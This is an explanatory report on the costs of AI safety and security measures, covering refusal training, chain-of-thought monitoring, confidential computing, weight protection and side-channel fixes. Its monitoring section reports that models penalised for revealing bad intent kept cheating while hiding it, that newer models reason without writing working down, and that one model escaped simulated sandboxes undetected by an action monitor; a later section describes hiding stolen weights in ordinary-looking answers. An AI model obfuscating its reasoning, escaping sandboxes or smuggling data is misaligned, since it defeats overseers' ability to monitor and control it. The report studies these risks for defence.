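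Customers also objected to a safeguard that probably had few false positives. Anthropic had restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier language models, and at first it didn't tell users when the restriction applied. The developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release, because users can't probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic called hiding the restriction "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

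These complaints come from individuals and don't show how many customers left or spent less, but they are evidence that labs feel pressure to reduce false positives. Anthropic says it is still working to make the safeguards on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, more precise. OpenAI says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol and responds more safely to dangerous ones, so a lab can sometimes improve both at once.

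### Does safety training make models worse at reasoning?

Unlike classifiers, safety training changes the model's weights and can damage its other abilities. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Researchers started with s1.1-32B, an open model that had already been trained to reason, and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They tried two sets of examples. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before answering. In DirectRefusal, it writes a short, fixed thought and refuses at once. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three maths and science benchmarks, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous questions.

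| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain roughly halved harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training.

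Results for two other models varied more. On a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, SafeChain reduced accuracy on GPQA, the science benchmark, by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the SafeChain examples, written by a related DeepSeek model, resembled the model's own reasoning. On the third model, LIMO, SafeChain reduced accuracy by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

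These losses probably overstate what a frontier lab would face. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and came after the reasoning training, with no reasoning problems mixed in to preserve the model's skills. Training a model repeatedly on the same short reasoning text may also teach it to reason less on every task. The experiment is evidence that crude safety training harms performance, but weaker evidence that all safety training must.

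Later research has mostly tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes one method and reviews others, including one that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) aims to improve safety without reducing general ability by first teaching a model to reason about safety, then training it on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods reduced the loss but left a slight one.

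*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. This shows that a model can be good at reasoning and relatively safe, but not whether safety training made these models worse at reasoning. Nobody knows how well they would have reasoned without it, and only a lab that has each model from both before and after that training can measure the difference.

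### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which may reveal a plan to cheat. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried using such monitors in training, penalising the model whenever its reasoning revealed bad intentions. Their paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that a little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the agents still cheated often, but their reasoning no longer revealed that they intended to.

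"Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" concludes that labs may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training strongly against the chain of thought. The lab gives up some improvement in the model so that its reasoning stays informative. It can try to recover the lost performance with a larger model or longer reasoning, in which case the tax is the extra computing.

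A lab may also have to turn down more efficient designs to keep a model's reasoning readable. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that Astra used recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token. This lets the model do more of its thinking without words. If a design like this did the same work with 20% less computing, a lab that rejected it would spend 25% more on computing than a rival that adopted it.

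OpenAI hadn't confirmed reports that it gave up visibility for capability, according to The Next Web (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His worry makes sense even if the reports were wrong, because a lab has less reason to keep giving up capability for visibility if it believes its rivals have stopped doing so.

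The written reasoning is also becoming less useful as models improve. A model can't easily hide anything in its chain of thought if it can't control what it writes there, but *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, can increase this control. It also found that better base models could solve more problems without writing anything down. Earlier OpenAI research had found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chain of thought, even when told exactly what to change, and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol but broke security and safety rules less often.

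The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported the same trend in December 2026. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

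AISI also tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Still, a lab that gives up readable reasoning to save computing power can't assume that watching a model's actions will make up for the loss.

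## What does it cost to protect model weights and users' data?

Safeguards on a model's behaviour work only while the lab controls the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its classifiers and strip out its other safeguards. Labs also handle their customers' prompts, which may contain medical records or trade secrets. Confidential computing can protect the weights and the prompts from whoever runs the machines. Researchers have measured its overhead much more carefully than that of other defences against theft.

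### How confidential computing works

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks. But a model normally works on unencrypted data, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, so anyone who controls the machine can read the prompts and weights in its memory. On a machine with Nvidia chips, confidential computing prevents this in four steps:

1. The main processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory. The cloud company's own software, which can normally read everything on the machine, never has the keys.
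2. The graphics chips, which run the model, start in a confidential mode. From then on, they and the main processor encrypt the data and commands they send each other.
3. The hardware proves what software it is running, a process called attestation. A checking program sends the graphics chip a random number. The chip takes digital fingerprints of its own software and signs them, together with the number, using a key that traces back to one built into the chip. The checker confirms that the signature is valid and compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's published list. The main processor provides a similar signed report about the virtual machine.
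4. If everything matches, the lab releases the key to its weights, and the machine decrypts them only inside its protected memory. Users can then send their encrypted prompts.

*EnclaveX* describes the attestation step in detail, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the release of the key. These steps protect the weights from the cloud company if a lab rents its machines. They can also protect users' prompts from the lab if users check the attestation themselves.

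*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other graphics chips, but that the next generation, Blackwell (which includes the B200), encrypts both. One alternative is to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this can be 10,000 times slower.

### Where the time goes

The graphics chip itself runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that nearly all the overhead comes from communication between chips.

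The main processor directs the graphics chip by sending it commands, such as an instruction to multiply two tables of numbers. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because in that mode the command has to pass through an encrypted channel. To find out how much this slows a model, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one decode step for a batch of eight requests. They first sent the step's commands, about 181 of them, separately, and then recorded the whole sequence in advance so that the main processor could start it with a single command.

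| How the commands were sent | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 times |
| One bundle | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 times |

With separate commands, confidential mode removed 58% of throughput. Bundling reduced the loss to about 3%.

Over 181 commands, the extra 12 microseconds per command add up to about 2,200 microseconds, which explains only part of the 3,700-microsecond slowdown in the first result. Either each command took about 20 extra microseconds in this test, or something else slowed the step too. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum, and measured about 31 microseconds per command on a machine with all eight chips in confidential mode.

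Real serving programs bundle the commands for only part of a step at a time. The widely used vLLM splits the bundle at every attention layer (where the model uses information from earlier tokens) and still sends about 185 commands per step. In the vLLM test that slowed by 1.50 times, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each step, close to the roughly 2.2 milliseconds that 185 commands would add at 12 microseconds each. Asad and Grunseid project that this overhead would fall towards 15% with larger batches.

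The 34% to 39% losses with the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, have a different cause. After each step, the program copies the new tokens back to the main processor. Normally the graphics chip starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, so with 64 simultaneous requests it was busy only 57% of the time instead of 74%. A patch hands the copying to a separate worker so the chip can keep working. This patch accounts for most of the reduction in the single-chip loss to around 1%. For the illustrative lab that spends $10 billion a year on inference, cutting the loss from 35% to 1% would save about $5.3 billion a year.

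Encryption also slows models that run on several chips, because it takes 10% to 18% of the capacity of the direct links between the chips. Software can't remove this overhead, but a lab can reduce how much data its chips exchange. When Asad and Grunseid ran a model on four chips instead of eight, the loss from encryption fell from about 3% to 1.5%. The four chips also produced 94% as many tokens as the eight, so eight chips were a poor use of hardware anyway.

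How a lab divides the work among its chips affects the performance loss most when prompts are long. When pairs of chips shared the work of each attention layer, the loss rose from 9.0% for prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. When each chip handled attention for its own requests, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The two tests used different models, and both used short answers and turned off some of the usual optimisations, but a well-run service could still lose more than the headline 1–3% if its customers send long prompts and want short answers.

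Training slows down more because the chips exchange a lot of data at every step. With the protection on, a training step on eight B200s took 13% longer for one model and 11% longer for another, equivalent to throughput losses of about 12% and 10%. Asad and Grunseid summarise this as 10–13%, which leaves out a test where 8-bit training took 24% longer. In that test, 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training even without the protection, so nobody would have chosen it. But if 8-bit training did shorten a lab's steps, sending data over the encrypted links would take up a larger share of each one.

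### Why other tests found different losses

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have a reason to prefer low overhead figures. They tested the same machine with confidential computing on and off, which makes the comparison hard to distort, but they still chose which workload to put in the headline.

*Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, found performance losses of 4% to 8% on a single H100. Intel supported the study and provided hardware, although the H100 test ran on rented Microsoft machines with AMD processors. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, published in July 2026 by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym, reports that throughput dropped by 17.7% for a small model and 21.1% for a larger one. However, the paper divides each difference by the speed of the protected machine, so these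 figures are cost overheads. The throughput losses were 15.0% and 17.5%.

| Test | Hardware | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | One to eight B200s | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0–17.5% |

The two H100 tests used different models, workloads and CPUs. Wang and colleagues didn't record where the time went, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. Software that makes the chip wait for commands or copies is a likely cause, given how much it mattered on the B200. The same delay may take up a larger share of the total time on a faster chip, because each step finishes sooner. That could be why the performance loss with stock software was larger on the B200 than either team found on the H100.

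Wang and colleagues also found that an average can hide long delays. With 32 simultaneous requests, the larger model's typical time to first token was 2.9 seconds normally and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because the protected machine had reached its limit and the unprotected one hadn't. At 40 and 50 requests, when both were close to their limits, the gap was under 10%. A provider that tested only at light load could run into this delay unexpectedly. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity.

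### What the tests leave out

None of these figures includes start-up time. *EnclaveX* measured about 1.2 seconds for attestation, but the checker ran on the same machine and some checks were skipped because the hardware and software didn't yet support them. Loading the weights takes longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the main processor to a graphics chip at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 without it. At those speeds, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory would take 52 seconds instead of 3.5. The delay hardly matters for a machine that runs one model for weeks, but it does matter for a provider that often switches models or starts machines to meet demand.

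A bigger gap is that Asad and Grunseid didn't measure slowdowns in the link between machines. Their 10–13% loss is for eight chips in one machine, and a frontier training run could lose far more. Large training runs use many machines, whose network cards normally read data straight from the graphics chips' memory. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the main processors. On the H100, this reduces the speed from 40 gigabytes per second to 3, according to earlier research that *Confidential LLM Inference* cites, and encrypting the network can add an overhead of up to 90%. The same limit affects inference services that run prefill and decode on separate machines. A new hardware standard would let network cards join the protected area directly, but it wasn't available on the machine Asad and Grunseid tested.

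The speed tests also don't measure whether the protection works. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two failures that became known in November at small providers that use confidential computing. At Phala, attackers used a monitoring dashboard to break into a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker used a flaw in the company's own software to reach an administrative feature of SGLang that the company had left without a password, then used that feature to run malicious code inside the protected area.

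Attestation couldn't have prevented the NEAR AI attack, because it proves which program is running but not that it is safe. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out the missing password in August but didn't find the two flaws that made the attack possible. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers use, from 2025, and of no bug bounty programme for it. Checking the software is therefore part of the cost of confidential computing. A provider that patches its serving program to reduce the overhead to 1% has to check the patches too.

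### Five levels of security against theft

Even perfect confidential computing wouldn't stop every theft, because a thief could bribe an employee or steal a backup. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attackers a lab could probably stop. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) summarise the levels in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*:

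| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

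Some early steps need little extra computing. The head of the group behind that draft said in the talk *Security* that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops but would probably restrict them to data centres. That restriction makes work less convenient for researchers but doesn't slow the model. Confidential computing helps at higher security levels, though today's chips don't meet the draft's requirements for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor to keep their memory isolated, and that the makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attacks.

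### Limiting how much data can leave

A thief who breaks into a data centre over the network still has to get the weights out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave the data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network. A large model's weights might take up 1,000 gigabytes, while a typical written answer takes up a few kilobytes. Anthropic already limits outbound data, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

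A popular service, though, sends out a lot of data. If a data centre produces 100 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, that is 400 gigabytes a day. A limit on outgoing data high enough to serve its customers would let a thief who controlled all the traffic take a one-terabyte model in two and a half days. A much lower limit would cut off customers.

Compression helps because text shrinks much more than weights do. If the data centre could compress its answers to a tenth of their size and lower the limit to match, stealing the weights would take 25 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the strongest model behind a very strict limit and letting it give only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the text that customers see. The text would be worse wherever those short answers can't make up for the weaker model's limitations.

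A thief who controls the serving machines can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by choosing between two equally natural words. To detect this, Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted machine rerun a random sample of answers and flag tokens the model wouldn't have chosen. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the machine can repeat those choices using the recorded seed, the starting value that generates the random numbers. In their experiments, rounding errors in the hardware left some doubt about only about 2% of tokens.

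On an open model with 30 billion weights, this limited a thief who wanted to avoid detection to less than 0.5% of the outbound data. Stealing a one-terabyte model undetected from a data centre that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the lab might have a better model, which would make the stolen one less valuable.

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it again, because the trusted machine can read the finished text in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues put the efficiency gain at three to five times for short texts. At that rate, checking every answer would add roughly 20–33% to the computing used to write answers, plus the computing needed to reread the prompts. Checking a random tenth would add 2–3%, plus a tenth of the rereading, and would probably still catch a thief who had to tamper with millions of answers.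 These percentages are estimated from chip efficiency, not measured on a running service.

### Isolated networks and slower research

The SL5 draft goes much further. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Security engineers from frontier labs helped to develop it. Under the draft, a lab would develop, train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in even more isolated parts of that network, called weight enclaves, with these restrictions:

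- Each enclave occupies a single site and has no network connection to any other enclave.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media.
- Only software that the lab has tested and signed can run there.
- Staff can't bring in phones or other wireless devices, and critical operations on the models need two people's approval.

The lab also has to build rooms that meet US government standards for classified work and have people review outside data before it enters the network.

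Lost inference throughput would hardly matter, because the network has no public-facing systems. The lab couldn't sell access to the models on the network, so it would lose that revenue, though it could still sell weaker models hosted elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues expect the network's main user to be a lab close to automating its own research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

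The main drawback for such a lab is probably slower research. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running new code on the weights, and training across several sites might be impossible. One workaround, described as speculative in the draft, is to carry updates between sites once a day. Chips normally exchange data at every training step, and a step took between 2 and 18 seconds in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

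Suppose the illustrative lab also spends $20 billion a year on computing for research, and these rules slow its research by 10%. It would lose about $2 billion worth of research a year, more than six times the $310 million that a 3% throughput loss would cost it on inference. A six-month project would also finish about 20 days late, which could matter more than the money if a rival is close behind. The 10% is only an illustration. No one seems to have publicly measured how much this level of security slows research, and the true figure could be much higher.

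Labs may also need to protect the methods they use to improve their models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar security levels for these methods. A lab can lock its weights in one building, but its methods are spread across documents, code and employees' heads, and some are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. To protect them, a lab would have to restrict what its researchers tell one another, which could slow research more than isolating the weights does.

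Labs have to make some decisions about SL5 before they need it, because secure buildings and chips with the right protections take years to plan. The task force therefore wants labs to prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A lab that prepares would pay for some of the construction even if it never switches.

### Who uses confidential inference in late 2026?

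Apple, Google and Meta were running private AI services of this kind by December 2025, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. These include Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, among others.

Among companies that sell access to models, Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault product in September 2026. OpenAI introduced Private Inference the same month and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The smaller providers Phala, NEAR AI and Venice advertise confidential computing, but their share of the market is tiny. Miller estimates that such providers handle at most 0.5% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, which sends requests to many companies' models.

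Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference, but 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) reports that the product Anthropic announced in September for businesses with sensitive data instead stores the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. Automated monitoring sends warnings directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't have to read anything. This restricts who can see stored data, whereas confidential computing also protects data while the model is using it.

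Privacy can conflict with the safeguards on a model's behaviour. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, and a lab can't look for it in data it can't read or hasn't kept. In August, Anthropic was requiring business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes that automated systems look for patterns across related requests and report only the type of activity to OpenAI, while the content stays under the customer's control. If a customer appealed against a block, OpenAI's staff could see the evidence only if the customer chose to share it. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved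 problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

Most of these services exist because customers want to keep their own data private. The same technology can protect a lab's weights, but only on the machines that use it. OpenAI's pilot covers a few customers, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would accept the overhead on all its inference. OpenAI hasn't yet said what it will charge for the service.

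## What do AI providers and customers choose when speed and protection conflict?

Nobody knows yet what customers would pay for Private Inference, but AI companies and their customers have already made similar choices. Three times since 2024, researchers have reported weaknesses in AI services or in the chips that run them, and the companies had to decide whether a fix was worth its drawbacks. AI companies also publish their prices for faster answers and for some kinds of protection.

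### Caches shared between customers

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as long instructions from an app's developer. With prompt caching, a provider can save the intermediate results from prefill and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. This saves computing and makes the answer start sooner. But if all customers share one cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. This is a side channel, a leak through something other than the intended output, in this case timing.

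In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared at least one model's cache among all their customers. At OpenAI, this affected a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search, but not the chat model in the test. The eighth provider, Anthropic, shared caches only within each customer's organisation, which matched its documentation.

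The simplest fix is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep much of the speed benefit, because different customers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings, but they didn't measure the loss. Turning caching off would lose far more. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed $8 for a million tokens of new input and $0.20 for a million cached tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gave the corresponding prices for GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 and $0.40. These discounts of 95% or more suggest that caching saves providers a lot of computing.

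In October 2024, Gu and colleagues told the eight providers what they had found and gave them at least 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as separating customers' caches or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the paper came out. The paper doesn't name the others or give any provider's reasons for not acting. The risk may have seemed small, since Gu and colleagues couldn't use the timing to reconstruct anyone's prompt word by word.

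### Encrypted conversations that reveal their topic

Chatbots usually send text to the user as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each data packet, and those patterns depend partly on the subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to pick out encrypted conversations about whether money laundering is legal from thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of the 28 models tested, they project that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that subject. This projection is extrapolated from tests on a single topic, so real eavesdroppers might do worse.

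McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini. The scores combine how many target conversations the classifier finds with how often it is right, and 100% is perfect.

| Fix | Cost | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | A little more data to send | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | Text appears in bursts | 98.2% | 94.8% |
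| Send fake messages among the real ones | 2–3 times the network traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending messages of equal size at a constant rate would give stronger protection, but it would use much more bandwidth and delay the text.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each message, and Mistral does something similar. Other providers declined to act, "citing various rationales", and several never replied despite repeated messages. The paper doesn't name these providers or give their reasons. The attack worked less well on Google's and Amazon's models, so those companies had less to fix. Google was already sending tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of messages.

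The companies that acted chose a partial fix that doesn't slow the text or take computing away from the model. Microsoft considers the remaining risk to its own service too small to matter in practice, and the test results partly support this. One model that scored 93.4% in the main experiment, without any fix, let an eavesdropper find 5% of the target conversations with no false alarms. If the eavesdropper had tried to find 10%, about 98% of the flagged conversations would have been on other subjects.

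OpenAI turns the random text on by default. In its developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, OpenAI describes the overhead as small and lets developers turn the protection off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. As with the Spectre patches, there are no public figures on how many have done so.

### Error correction on rented chips

The third weakness is in the memory of graphics chips. Reading one row of memory over and over can change data in the rows next to it, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation chip, and used it to make AI models less accurate. Nvidia recommends turning on error correction, which stores extra data so that the chip can detect and repair small errors. On the A6000, this slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of the memory. Less memory can also mean smaller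 batches of requests, so a busy language model might slow down more than the speed tests suggest.

Ten months later, *GPUBreach* (2026) reported that two cloud companies were still renting out A6000 and similar A4000 chips with error correction off by default. The researchers withheld the companies' names to protect customers. The researchers, not the companies, attribute the default to error correction's overhead. They add that customers who have a machine to themselves may prefer to leave error correction off, since nobody had shown that the attack worked there.

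Customers who did turn on error correction got less protection than they might have expected. *GPUThor* (September 2026) describes attacks that cause up to 23,500 times as many memory errors as earlier attacks, and concludes that error correction isn't a secure defence on these chips.

These cases fit the pattern from cloud computing, where companies absorb a small overhead for everyone and leave a larger one to the customer, but three cases can't establish that overhead was the reason. OpenAI and Microsoft also had more customers' private conversations to protect than a company that rents out workstation chips. The error-correction case is weak evidence about frontier labs, because the chips in large data centres mostly use another type of memory, on which nobody had demonstrated the attack by May 2026.

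### What buyers pay for speed and for protection

The largest labs charge extra for speed and for some forms of protection, so their price lists allow a rough comparison. The table uses the two November price pages and Anthropic's August rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which also covers Claude models sold through other companies' clouds. Two of the options are for government work. FedRAMP is the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and GovCloud is a separate part of AWS for government agencies and their contractors.

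The table also includes dedicated capacity, from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025), and the charge for confidential computing, from Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*.

| Option | Seller | Charge compared with the standard price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | +100% | 21 November 2026 |
| Ultrafast mode, GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | +200%, rising to +500% on 1 March 2027 | 21 November 2026 |
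| Fast mode, Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | +100% | 21 November 2026 |
| Background requests, finished within 8 hours | OpenAI | −40% | 21 November 2026 |
| Processing in a chosen region | OpenAI | +10% | 21 November 2026 |
| Processing only in the US, Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | +10% | 21 November 2026 |
| Regional processing of Claude on AWS or Google Cloud | Anthropic | +10% | 31 August 2026 |
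| FedRAMP service | OpenAI | +10% | 21 November 2026 |
| Claude on AWS GovCloud | Anthropic | +20% | 31 August 2026 |
| Dedicated capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AWS | Fixed monthly price for each 1,000 tokens a minute, for one or three months | November 2025 |
| Confidential virtual machine | Google Cloud | Flat fee per virtual processor and per gigabyte of memory | Undated |

A customer who sends Claude Fable 5.2 a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back would pay $16,000 at standard prices. Keeping the work in the US would add $1,600, and fast mode would add $16,000. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same standard prices, but its ultrafast mode would add $32,000, or $80,000 from March.

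The fast-mode premium and the regional surcharge have different bases, so they don't show that customers value speed ten times as much as protection. Anthropic's fast mode is up to 2.5 times faster, and OpenAI advertises the same figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Fast mode for API Customers*. To reach that speed, providers probably run fewer requests together, which uses more hardware per request. The regional surcharge is for keeping requests in the US. According to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, requests without this restriction may go to other regions "for speed and availability", so the restriction makes it harder for Anthropic to use idle chips elsewhere.

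Regional processing helps a company comply with rules about where its data can go, but it doesn't stop Anthropic or OpenAI from reading the data, or a thief from taking the weights. Confidential computing addresses those risks, but labs have barely started selling it. Cloud companies rent out confidential machines on which customers can run open models, but the selection can be narrow. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announced confidential machines in one size, with a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip, at three locations.

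A 10% surcharge could pay for substantial protection. The illustrative lab earns $20 billion from inference that costs it $10 billion, so the surcharge would raise $2 billion, enough to cover a 20% increase in costs. That corresponds to a throughput loss of about 17%, which is several times the 1–3% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured for well-configured confidential computing, but only half the loss they measured with standard software.

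Customers sometimes can't buy both speed and protection. In September, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-6 Astra's fast mode as unavailable to customers who kept their data in the EU. OpenAI hasn't published how many customers chose fast mode and how many chose to keep their data in the EU.

The list prices don't show how many customers pay them either. A company can advertise an option that hardly anyone buys, and large customers often negotiate. Anthropic makes private offers to some customers who buy through AWS, and those whose contracts already required US processing keep their old terms. The surcharges also may not closely reflect demand. OpenAI charges 10% extra for regional processing, and so does Anthropic on its own service, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. Cost and demand are unlikely to be the same in all five places, so sellers probably settled on a convenient round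 number and followed one another.

### What business buyers require

Many businesses and government agencies will only buy from providers that meet certain protection requirements. They may require a security certificate, which involves an outside audit of the provider's controls, or a promise not to keep their data. Federal agencies generally need FedRAMP approval. A provider that doesn't meet these conditions can lose the whole contract, which is a much stronger reason to accept an overhead than a 10% surcharge is.

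Suppose customers who account for 5% of the illustrative lab's sales will leave unless it adopts a protection that adds 10% to the cost of serving requests. They bring in $1 billion a year and cost $500 million to serve, so losing them would reduce the lab's annual profit by $500 million. Protecting only their requests would be worthwhile at $50 million a year, but protecting everyone's would cost $1 billion, more than the profit it would save.

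Buyers' requirements will therefore tend to produce separate, protected services, which work well for customers' own data but do little for the weights.

Buyers with strict requirements may also have to accept a weaker model. On 31 August, the best Claude model Anthropic listed for GovCloud was Opus 5, at 20% above the global price. The more capable Fable 5.1 wasn't sold there. Anthropic gave no reason in the rate card, and approval may take time. But an agency that bought Opus 5 through GovCloud paid a surcharge for a less capable model than a private company could buy.

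A certificate gives a provider little reason to do more than the auditor requires. Once all the main providers have one, it no longer helps a buyer choose between them. Confirming that a company reviews its access lists also doesn't test whether the company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

There seem to be no public surveys or sales figures showing how often these requirements change which AI provider wins a contract. In the November survey cited by Patience, many companies complained about limits on their use of Claude, but the survey concerned capacity. Providers' efforts to win or keep these customers are better evidence. Some businesses require zero data retention, which conflicts with Anthropic's default of keeping data from its Fable models for 30 days. To serve these customers, Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors data stored in the customer's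 own systems.

That service wasn't ready in November. Until it is, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with zero retention and add the monitoring later. Anthropic seems to have accepted a temporary gap in its monitoring so these customers could keep using its best generally available model, though its classifiers can presumably still block individual requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers are eligible.

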